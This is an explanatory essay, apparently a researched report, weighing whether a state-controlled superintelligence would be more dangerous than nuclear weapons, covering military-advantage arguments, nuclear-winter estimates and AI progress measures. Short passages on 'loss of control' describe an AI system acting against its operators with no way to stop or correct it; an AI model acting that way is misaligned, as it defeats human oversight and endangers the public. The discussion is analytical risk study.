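# Could a government-controlled superintelligence be more dangerous than any existing weapon?

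## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a system that researchers agree has reached that level. Since 2024, some AI researchers, defence analysts and technology executives have argued that a state that controlled a superintelligence would have a more dangerous weapon than any that now exists, including nuclear weapons. The argument has already reached policy advice. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended developing human-level AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (cited in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

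### Who makes the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest early statement of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he calls superintelligence the "most powerful weapon" mankind has ever developed. He expects a lead of a couple of years to give one country complete dominance, even over rivals with nuclear arms, because a state with billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

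Two further statements followed in March 2025. One was *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals might stand as little chance against it as the Aztecs did against the Conquistadors.

The other came from Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) listed the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon" first. His example was a capability so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's computer defences that its owner could win with the opening cyberattack. Mitre based the testimony on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel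 Predd that February, and he used much more careful language than Aschenbrenner, writing that AGI "might" do these things. When RAND staff took the same work to Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center described the technology as plausible and its pace as very uncertain.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made the bluntest comparison with nuclear weapons, but it is easy to misapply. "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing," he said in *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I.*, an episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show, on 29 September 2026. Both the Danish journalist Panduro (2026), in *Bill Gates med ny advarsel*, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, quote the line. Osmonbekov reports that Gates was talking about bioterrorism by small groups that use AI to make a pathogen worse than smallpox, a task that once took the resources of a state.

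Gates had told NBC much the same a few days earlier. *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying that no weapon has matched "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". In October he repeated the nuclear comparison to Vatican News and added that AI might also do more good than nuclear energy, according to *比尔·盖茨最新专访* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu.

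So Gates was talking about present systems in private hands, and his point somewhat weakens the claim about governments. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks only nation states used to have the power to design a new pathogen. If so, AI makes the most difference to people who never had that power. A government with a serious weapons programme also gains something, but it starts with far more capability.

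### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, the level below superintelligence. Writers switch between the two terms, which matters here because Mitre's warning concerns AGI. The Washington Times (2025) blurred the distinction further by explaining RAND's use of "AGI" as a theoretical system that outperforms human abilities. Mitre illustrated the idea by asking the senators to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. None of those programmers would be superhuman. The military effect would come from having a million of them available on demand, so a state might get something like a wonder weapon well before it got a superintelligence.

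A superintelligence is "government-controlled" if a state decides what to use it for and the system does what the state's officials direct. Either condition can fail without the other. A ministry could own a system that ignores its orders, or a company could run an obedient system that no ministry can command. The second situation is nearer to the present, since private companies build the leading systems, as Mitre told the committee. A government that wanted control would have to build its own system, take charge of a company's, or steal one. Aschenbrenner worries a great deal about theft, because a model's "weights" (the numbers it learns in training) are stored in a file that a spy can copy.

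*Uplift* is how much more a person or organisation can do with an AI system than with their existing tools alone. It is the right measure for a state because states already have laboratories, hackers and bombs.

*Second-strike capability* is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack. It depends on forces that an attacker cannot count on destroying first, such as submarines at sea and mobile land-based missile launchers. Katzke and Futerman point to a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to prioritize "highly survivable systems" of this kind, so that neither side would have a reason to strike first. A *disarming first strike* would destroy or disable all of a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Strategists also call this a "splendid first strike", a phrase Mitre adapted when he spoke of a "splendid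 first cyber strike". A *decisive military advantage* is a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including nuclear-armed ones, without suffering unacceptable damage.

Finally, much confusion comes from mixing claims that have very different support. A capability is *demonstrated* if someone has shown it in a test or in the world, as in Gates's example of AI models that find security bugs in code people had checked for more than twenty years. A capability is *extrapolated* if it lies further along a measured trend. For example, if test scores for some skill had doubled every year for five years, a forecast for the sixth would be an extrapolation. A capability is *assumed* if the only ground for it is that a superintelligence could presumably do it. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a superintelligence might find a way of "remotely deactivating all the nukes" is an assumption. It could prove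 true, but no present evidence makes it more or less likely.

### Two readings of "more dangerous"

The claim could mean that the system would let a government kill more people or destroy more than any existing weapon can, or that it would give one state a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner asserts both, often in the same paragraph. He predicts new weapons of mass destruction with a thousandfold increase in power, and says the leading state could wipe out a rival's military without taking significant casualties.

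Neither reading implies the other. Nuclear weapons are immensely destructive, yet they give no nuclear power a decisive advantage over another, because the other side can retaliate. An engineered plague might also give no advantage, or even leave the country that released it worse off, if it spread back there. A state that could quietly switch off its rival's missiles and radars would have a decisive advantage even if nobody died. Whether that counts as "more dangerous than nuclear weapons" depends on what the state does next.

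The danger to a government's own citizens fits neither reading very well. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that would never join a coup. Bombs do neither of these things for a government, so comparing superintelligence with them does not help much here.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Hendrycks and colleagues list it as a threat separate from rival states and terrorists, and Mitre's fourth problem is an AGI that behaves as an independent actor on the world stage. People who say that superintelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons often mean this risk, which is close to the opposite of a government-controlled weapon.

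### The superweapon list

Most people who argue for the claim say little about what the weapon would be. Hendrycks and colleagues do list possible weapons, and they sort the advantages into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to one state's will.

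| Possible superweapon in Hendrycks and colleagues | Tier it would serve | What a rival would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys critical infrastructure | Subnuclear dominance | Power, water, communications and the like |
| Exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices, which burn out electronics | Subnuclear dominance | Equipment within range of the pulse |
| Next-generation drones | Subnuclear dominance | Parity in conventional war |
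| "Transparent ocean" | Strategic monopoly | The hiding places of its missile submarines |
| Pinpointing of all mobile missile launchers | Strategic monopoly | The hiding places of its land-based missiles |
| "Fog of war machine" that generates elaborate deceptions | Strategic monopoly | A reliable picture of what is happening |
| Missile defence that stops retaliation | Strategic monopoly | The use of whatever missiles survive |
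| "Unknown unknowns" | Strategic monopoly | Nobody can say |

The tiers rank weapons by their effect on deterrence, not by how many people they would kill. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure might kill a very large number of people, but it is in the lower tier because the victim's nuclear forces would survive and could retaliate. The risk of retaliation means a government would have to think hard before using it on a nuclear power. The upper tier includes technologies that would hurt nobody directly, such as better undersea sensors.

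The upper-tier items also depend on each other. Finding every submarine achieves little if the other side can still launch its land-based missiles, so a state would probably need several of these capabilities to work almost perfectly at the same time. Hendrycks and colleagues say each one "could" or "might" happen, and the last row is a placeholder that no evidence could count against.

### In what sense a general-purpose system is a weapon

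A superintelligence would presumably also be good at tax law and cancer research, so calling it a weapon needs some defence.

The description is literal in one case, when the target is a computer that the system can reach over a network. The system can then carry out the attack itself, and the government needs little more than the model and the machines that run it. This is why cyberattack is Mitre's leading example of a wonder weapon.

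Everything else on the list is hardware. Somebody has to build, test and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe superintelligence as "not merely a new weapon" and call it a way to speed up all future military innovation. On that description, it resembles the Los Alamos laboratory more than the bomb developed there. Mitre likewise advises the government to experiment with AI and look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon, which would be strange advice if the AI were already the weapon.

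Aschenbrenner is claiming that a superintelligence, like a laboratory, can be more important than any one of its products. This makes the comparison with nuclear weapons uneven, because warheads already exist and a government can launch them on a single order, while the products of a superintelligence would arrive after some delay. Much of what follows depends on how long that delay is.

### The argument in premises

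Stated in full, the case for a decisive military advantage needs something like the following:

1. **Possession.** One state comes to direct a superintelligence before its rivals do.
2. **Obedience.** The system does what that state's officials tell it to do.
3. **Speed.** The system produces a leap in military capability so fast that rivals can neither match it nor stop it in time.
4. **Deterrence.** The new capabilities defeat the rivals' nuclear deterrents.
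5. **Use.** The government uses the advantage, or threatens to and is believed.

If all five hold, the rest of the world is at that government's mercy. The argument for greater destruction doesn't depend on speed or deterrence. It requires only that the system would let a government do more harm than it could with the weapons it already has, which is much harder to show for a country with thousands of warheads than for one with none.

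The speed and deterrence premises are Katzke and Futerman's two conditions for a decisive military advantage. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument, to show that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating even if its advocates were right about what the winner would gain. Their paper therefore explains what the claim requires but gives no evidence that those requirements will hold.

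Speed matters because advantage is relative. Katzke and Futerman reason that if superintelligence improved a country's forces gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. If the outcome were visible early, they could also interfere with the leader's project before it succeeded. AGI might well spread gradually through economies, as industrial technology did, with the benefits going to whichever state adopted it best. Mitre's second problem, in which militaries adopt AGI at scale and the balance of power shifts, fits this scenario. Much could still go wrong, but no state would suddenly acquire a wonder weapon.

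Katzke and Futerman also connect the speed premise to the risk of losing control. The premise requires capabilities to grow extremely fast, which they say is when, in theory, that risk is highest. A stronger case for speed therefore makes it harder to assume obedience.

Aschenbrenner's main support for the speed premise is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with perhaps a 20- to 30-year lead in technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The war does show that a moderate lead can be decisive without godlike technology, but the coalition's lead was in equipment it had already built in quantity and trained its soldiers to use. Aschenbrenner's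 argument also depends on robot factories to turn a lead in AI into a lead of that kind, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much "frictions" would slow things down.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is not evidence for the deterrence premise. Aschenbrenner bases that premise on sensors that could locate the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that could sabotage missiles in their bases, and vastly better missile defence. He assumes most of this. His one real case is Iran's attack on Israel, in which he says the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. The remaining three or so could destroy several cities if they carried nuclear rather than conventional warheads. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of losing even one city is enough to keep the United States out of an all-out war with China that it might otherwise win.

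## What the most dangerous existing weapons can do

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one atomic bomb each in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Those two attacks are the only direct evidence of what a nuclear weapon does to a populated city. Wellerstein (2020), in *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, says the death toll is probably unknowable, partly because the war had already disrupted both cities. Statista gives the usual range for both cities together as 110,000 to 210,000 deaths.

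### Present arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and most of the others were retired American and Russian warheads awaiting dismantlement. Roughly 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

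SIPRI (2026) lists 5,420 warheads for Russia and 5,042 for the United States, together about 86% of the world total. China is next with 620. The world total has fallen far from its mid-1980s peak of more than 70,000 (L'Orient Today, *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026).

These figures are estimates. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, count 3,912 deployed warheads, a hundred fewer than the SIPRI chapter. The United States and Russia published data on their deployed forces under the New START treaty, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the estimates may become less accurate.

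### Deaths in a nuclear war

The most widely quoted death tolls come from university climate, crop and fishery modellers, who in 2022 simulated six possible week-long wars. Five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

| Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Deaths from famine by the end of the second year |
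|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 27 million | 5 | 255 million |
| 250 | 15 | 52 million | 16 | 926 million |
| 250 | 50 | 97 million | 27 | 1.4 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 127 million | 37 | 2.1 billion |
| 500 | 100 | 164 million | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 150 | 5.3 billion |

A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. In the first row, each weapon of that size kills 270,000 people on average, more than the high estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. In the last row, each weapon is nearly seven times as powerful but kills only about 82,000. South Asian cities are very crowded, and an attacker with thousands of warheads presumably runs out of big cities, so direct deaths don't rise in proportion to the size of an arsenal.

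Two of the rows also go beyond what the countries could do today. India and Pakistan have about 360 warheads between them, not 500. The last war uses 4,400, which is more than all the warheads now deployed in the world, so the combatants would have to bring some out of storage. They would also have to aim all 4,400 at cities.

Most of the deaths in the table come from hunger. The proposed mechanism begins when nuclear explosions set cities alight and some of the fires merge into firestorms. Rising hot air carries black soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight warms the soot and lifts it higher, so it spreads round the world and stays up for years. Less sunlight reaches the ground, temperatures drop and harvests fail. In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fall by 7% on average over the first five years. In the largest, they fall by about 90% in the third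 and fourth years.

The famine figures depend on politics as well as climate, because the modellers assume that countries stop exporting food. After the smallest war, the world would still grow enough for everyone if people shared it evenly. Even in the 47-million-tonne case, there could be enough if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, households wasted nothing and food went where it was needed. That is unrealistic, but it means the 2.5 billion deaths in that row depend partly on the assumption that countries would hoard food. After the largest war, there would be too little food however people shared it.

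Soot would also damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even an India–Pakistan war would cause thousands of additional skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, though these would add little to the total death toll.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

The main challenge to the recent estimates comes from Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) simulated the smallest war in the table, with 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. None of the simulations produced a "nuclear winter", the name scientists gave in the 1980s to the severe cooling that soot might cause. Earlier studies had mostly started with soot already high in the atmosphere, but the Los Alamos team also modelled the fireball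 and the fire. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather removes it fairly quickly.

They also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly between about 9 and 13 kilometres, and got cooling similar to that in the earlier work. So the two sides mostly agree about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison published by a research centre at Nagasaki University, also attributes their opposite conclusions to how each group treats the source of the soot and the kind of fire that follows a bomb.

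Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, ran for too short a time, and left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which would help smoke rise. The laboratory's *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) concedes that the simulated fire never became a firestorm and that the effect of clouds needs more research. It defends the result by arguing that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres, where most buildings are concrete.

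A second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then found that a regional nuclear war might or might not cool the climate. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) varied the amount of fuel that burns. With 1 gram per square centimetre, rain soon removed the soot and global temperatures didn't change. With 16 grams and a hundred simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The soot reduced sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

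Neither laboratory simulated a war between the United States and Russia in these papers. A comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly points out that results for Hiroshima-sized bombs may not apply to much larger thermonuclear ones. The bombing of Nagasaki did not cause a firestorm, but in a large war there would be thousands of strikes on cities, each of which could cause one.

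*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that the US Congress requested from the National Academies, gives no death toll. The committee did no quantitative modelling of its own and did not connect particular wars to particular outcomes. It found the largest uncertainties at the two ends of the chain, in how cities burn and how societies respond, and warned that uncertainty accumulates at every step between them. It also criticised earlier studies for assuming that a state would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table. But Congress excluded radioactive fallout from the committee's remit, so the review doesn't cover everything that would kill people.

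Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, thinks institutional interests explain much of the disagreement. University scientists have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it, and Ross sides with the universities. If the universities are right, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit itself might still starve, which some of these scientists call "self-assured destruction". That possibility gives the laboratories' sponsors a reason to prefer the milder answer and opponents of nuclear weapons a reason to prefer the harsher one. The Livermore study, in which cooling did occur when enough fuel burned, doesn't fit neatly into either camp. A United Nations panel will report on the question in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

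Existing nuclear arsenals could probably kill tens or hundreds of millions of people directly. Famine caused by soot from the fires might kill billions more. The evidence for the famine estimate is much weaker, but nobody has refuted it for a large war.

### Why biological and cyber weapons have killed fewer people

Nuclear weapons haven't killed hundreds of millions of people either, but governments have shown in tests that the warheads and missiles work, so the estimate of direct deaths extrapolates from working weapons. Nobody has comparably demonstrated a plague or a cyberattack that could kill a large part of a country.

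Several states have run pathogen programmes, but pathogens are hard to use as weapons. One that doesn't pass between people, such as anthrax, harms only those directly exposed, so the attacker has to spread a large amount of it effectively. A contagious one could spread on its own, but the attacker can't control whom it infects or recall it once released.

Hackers have cut off electricity and damaged equipment. But code usually kills people only through the machines it controls, and operators can often restart those machines or run them by hand. To kill millions, an attack would have to disrupt power, water or food supplies for much longer than past repairs have taken.

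### Seven dimensions of danger

The number of deaths a weapon can cause is only part of what makes it dangerous, so the table below compares three kinds of weapon on seven dimensions. The entries are rough judgements that assume the attacker is a state, and individual weapons of each kind vary a lot.

| Dimension | Nuclear weapons | Contagious pathogen | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
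| Greatest possible harm: deaths in the worst plausible case | Hundreds of millions; billions if the famine estimates are right | Possibly comparable, but undemonstrated | Unknown; depends on how long services stay down |
| Speed: time from decision to harm | Minutes to hours, then years of famine | Weeks to months | Seconds once inside, but long preparation |
| Precision: whether the attacker can confine the harm to a target | Good for the explosion, poor for fallout and soot | Very poor | Sometimes good; some code spreads beyond its target |
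| Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm | None | None for the dead; vaccines may limit the spread | Often high |
| Ease of acquisition: what it takes to get one | Scarce material and large facilities; nine states have succeeded | Less equipment, considerable skill | Skilled people and computers |
| Attribution: whether the victim can tell who did it | Usually easy for a missile | Hard, since an attack may look like a natural outbreak | Slow and open to dispute |
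| Retaliation: whether fear of an answer deters use | Strongly, against a nuclear-armed victim | Less, if the attacker expects to stay hidden | Only partly |

Nuclear weapons can do extreme harm, but several of their other properties help explain why nobody has used one in war since 1945. They are hard to get, the victim can tell where a missile came from, and a nuclear-armed victim can hit back. A cyberattack does far less damage, but a government may find it much easier to order one because it can deny responsibility and hope that the other side will repair the damage rather than retaliate.

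A weapon can become more dangerous as it becomes less destructive. A reversible attack that switches off a power grid for a day does less harm than one that destroys the grid, so an official may be more willing to approve it. Greater precision can have the same effect, since a weapon that spares civilians is easier to justify using.

### Expected harm

One way to express this is to multiply the probability that someone uses a weapon by the harm it would do:

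*expected harm = probability of use × harm if used*

Suppose that weapon A would kill 100 million people and has a 0.1% chance of use in a given year. Its expected harm is 100,000 deaths a year. Weapon B would kill only 10 million, a tenth as many, but it has a 2% chance of use, which is twenty times as high. Its expected harm is 200,000 deaths a year. B is much less destructive than A and, by this measure, twice as dangerous. (The comparison works only if A's probability is 5% or less, since twenty times anything higher would exceed 100%.)

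Real weapons don't have a single harm figure. A nuclear war could involve one warhead or thousands, so calculating the expected harm means multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The soot dispute matters here because famine can dominate the total even for someone who strongly doubts nuclear winter. In the largest war above, the bombs directly kill 360 million people and famine kills 5.3 billion. Someone who thought the famine estimate had only a 10% chance of being right, and that otherwise nobody would starve, would still have to add 530 million expected deaths, more than the bombs cause directly.

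The formula has serious limits, and the first is that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Nuclear weapons have not been used in war for 81 years. If the risk had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of such a record would have been about 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The record fits both rates reasonably well, even though they differ by a factor of ten. A weapon that doesn't exist yet has no record, so any figure for its probability of use is a judgement about how governments would behave.

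The formula also leaves out what a weapon does without being fired. A government that can credibly threaten destruction may get its way without killing anyone, and its weapon would then score zero. This makes the formula a poor fit for the claim about decisive military advantage, where the main fear may be submission rather than death. The formula also omits a weapon's possible benefits, such as the large conventional wars that some people credit nuclear deterrence with preventing.

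The formula works worst for harms that end civilisation or cripple it permanently. Multiplying probability by deaths makes a 1% chance of killing eight billion people equal to the certain death of 80 million. But the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild and have children, while human extinction would also prevent all the generations that might have followed. How much worse that makes extinction depends on what people owe to those who don't yet exist, which the formula doesn't measure. A collapse from which the survivors never recover raises the same difficulty, even if many people remain alive.

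The largest war in the table might be such a case, although the model doesn't show extinction. In most countries, fewer than a quarter of the people would survive the first two years. Australia and New Zealand would do much better, provided they could cope with the refugees. About a billion people would be left worldwide, but no crop model can show whether they could rebuild an industrial society.

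If the end of civilisation counts as infinitely bad, any weapon with even a tiny chance of causing it has infinite expected harm, so expected harm cannot be used to rank such weapons against each other. On this basis, an advocate could rank superintelligence above any weapon with finite harms without producing evidence of what superintelligence can do. Someone else could do the same for nuclear weapons by pointing to nuclear winter. It is therefore better to state the worst case and its probability separately, with the evidence for each, than to report only their product.

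## How far present systems are from superintelligence

The best AI systems of late 2026 solve mathematical problems that almost no human can solve, but they still do worse than competent researchers at tasks that require judgement. How soon anyone could build a superintelligence depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, though the model itself may need only minutes. To find a model's time horizon, METR times people on a large set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks.

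*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. The best models then had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

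The 12-hour figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the figure for a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much.

In November 2026, METR published new results using much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

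That would be a remarkable system, but it might not be a superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that even an infinite horizon would only mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It could still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

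The tasks are also unlike most real work. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that a computer has to be able to score every task. He also quotes METR's list of ways the original tasks differ from real work: they involved no other agents, rarely limited the resources a model could use and rarely punished mistakes. A military operation involves an enemy, limited resources and serious consequences for mistakes, so the time horizon is a particularly poor guide to how well a model would perform in one.

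METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a similar gap in data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic.

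### Indexes and mathematics

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of about 126. The research organisation scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. It is useful for measuring the pace of progress, but it can't show how far present systems are from superintelligence, because nobody knows what score a superintelligence would get.

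A single test has the opposite problem, since models can reach the top of it. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems on which the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge claimed that he and Claude had proved something much harder, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* initially reported that he had not published a human-readable version or said that any outsider had checked the files. Lean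 can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

The claim has since gained support. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a day after Alpöge published the 17-million-line code, two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, put his confidence at "98 or 99 percent". The claim has yet to receive wider scrutiny.

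If the proof holds, it is probably the best evidence so far that AI can help solve problems beyond the reach of the best human experts. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that near the end it "far outpaced me". But he chose the problem and found the approach. Mathematics also suits present training methods unusually well because a computer can check the answer, which it can't do for a war plan.

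### The feedback loop

The usual argument for a quick move from strong AI to superintelligence dates from 1965. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Hendrycks and colleagues describe a version for present technology, in which many AI systems do AI research autonomously. The systems propose changes to how models learn, test them, keep what works and train a successor, which then takes over the research.

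The simplest model of this loop has one equation:

*dA/dt = k × A^r*

*A* is the AI's capability, *dA/dt* is how fast it is improving, and *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace. Everything turns on *r*. If *r* is 1, doubling the AI's capability doubles the speed of improvement, and growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, each improvement helps less than that. If it is above 1, each helps more. It follows from the equation that every doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes two years:

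| *r* | Length of the first four doublings (years) | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | About 150 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Just under 4 years |

The first row is a loop that dies out, meaning that progress continues but keeps slowing. The last row matches computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example, in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The equation gives infinite capability after exactly four years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this would really happen. They expect something to stop the process first, perhaps at a very high level of capability.

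Ord's own objection is that the equation treats every improvement as feeding back at once. In practice each cycle of improvement takes time, which he calls the generation time. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making technology could take decades. If there is any minimum generation time, capability can't become infinite by a fixed date, however much each cycle adds. Ord thinks progress could plausibly accelerate from human speed to a much faster but steady machine speed, and eventually level off.

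The case for a decisive military advantage doesn't depend on infinite growth, though. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same figure to illustrate the risks of a fast loop, which they think would tempt states hoping to overtake their rivals. A state that started such a loop six months before its rival would have gained five years of AI progress by the time the rival began. But it would not have five years' worth of new weapons, because factories and field tests would not speed up in the same way.

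### Why the loop might die out

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with three quantities: how much improvements in AI raise research productivity, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Most critics focus on how quickly progress gets harder.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) that an intelligence explosion requires implausibly fast growth, sustained for a long time. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call his paper perhaps one of the two strongest attacks on the idea. One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have found this in fields from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required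 ever more research.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) makes the same point mathematically. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort a system puts into improving itself, divided by its resistance to improvement. Benthall replies that resistance may also rise with intelligence. If it rises in proportion, the two effects cancel, and intelligence grows at a constant rate instead of exploding (*r* is 0 in the equation above). This shows that an explosion isn't inevitable, but not how resistance behaves in real AI research.

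Computing power may be another limit. An AI company could run a million copies of a good automated researcher, but the copies would still need chips to test their ideas. If each test of a new training method takes a week on thousands of chips, additional researchers would mostly be waiting for their turn. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the loop of AI improving AI stalls if research labour and computing power are "gross complements", meaning roughly that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. They tried to measure whether this is the case, but the results were inconclusive.

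An essay in Persuasion objects more broadly that intelligence is not a single measurable quantity and that virtually every process of improvement reaches a steady state. The first point is a good reason to distrust any single curve of "intelligence", but it is a weaker objection to the military claim, since a government could gain a great deal from a system that was superhuman only at hacking and engineering. The second is probably true, but the steady state could be far above human ability.

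### Evidence from the AI companies

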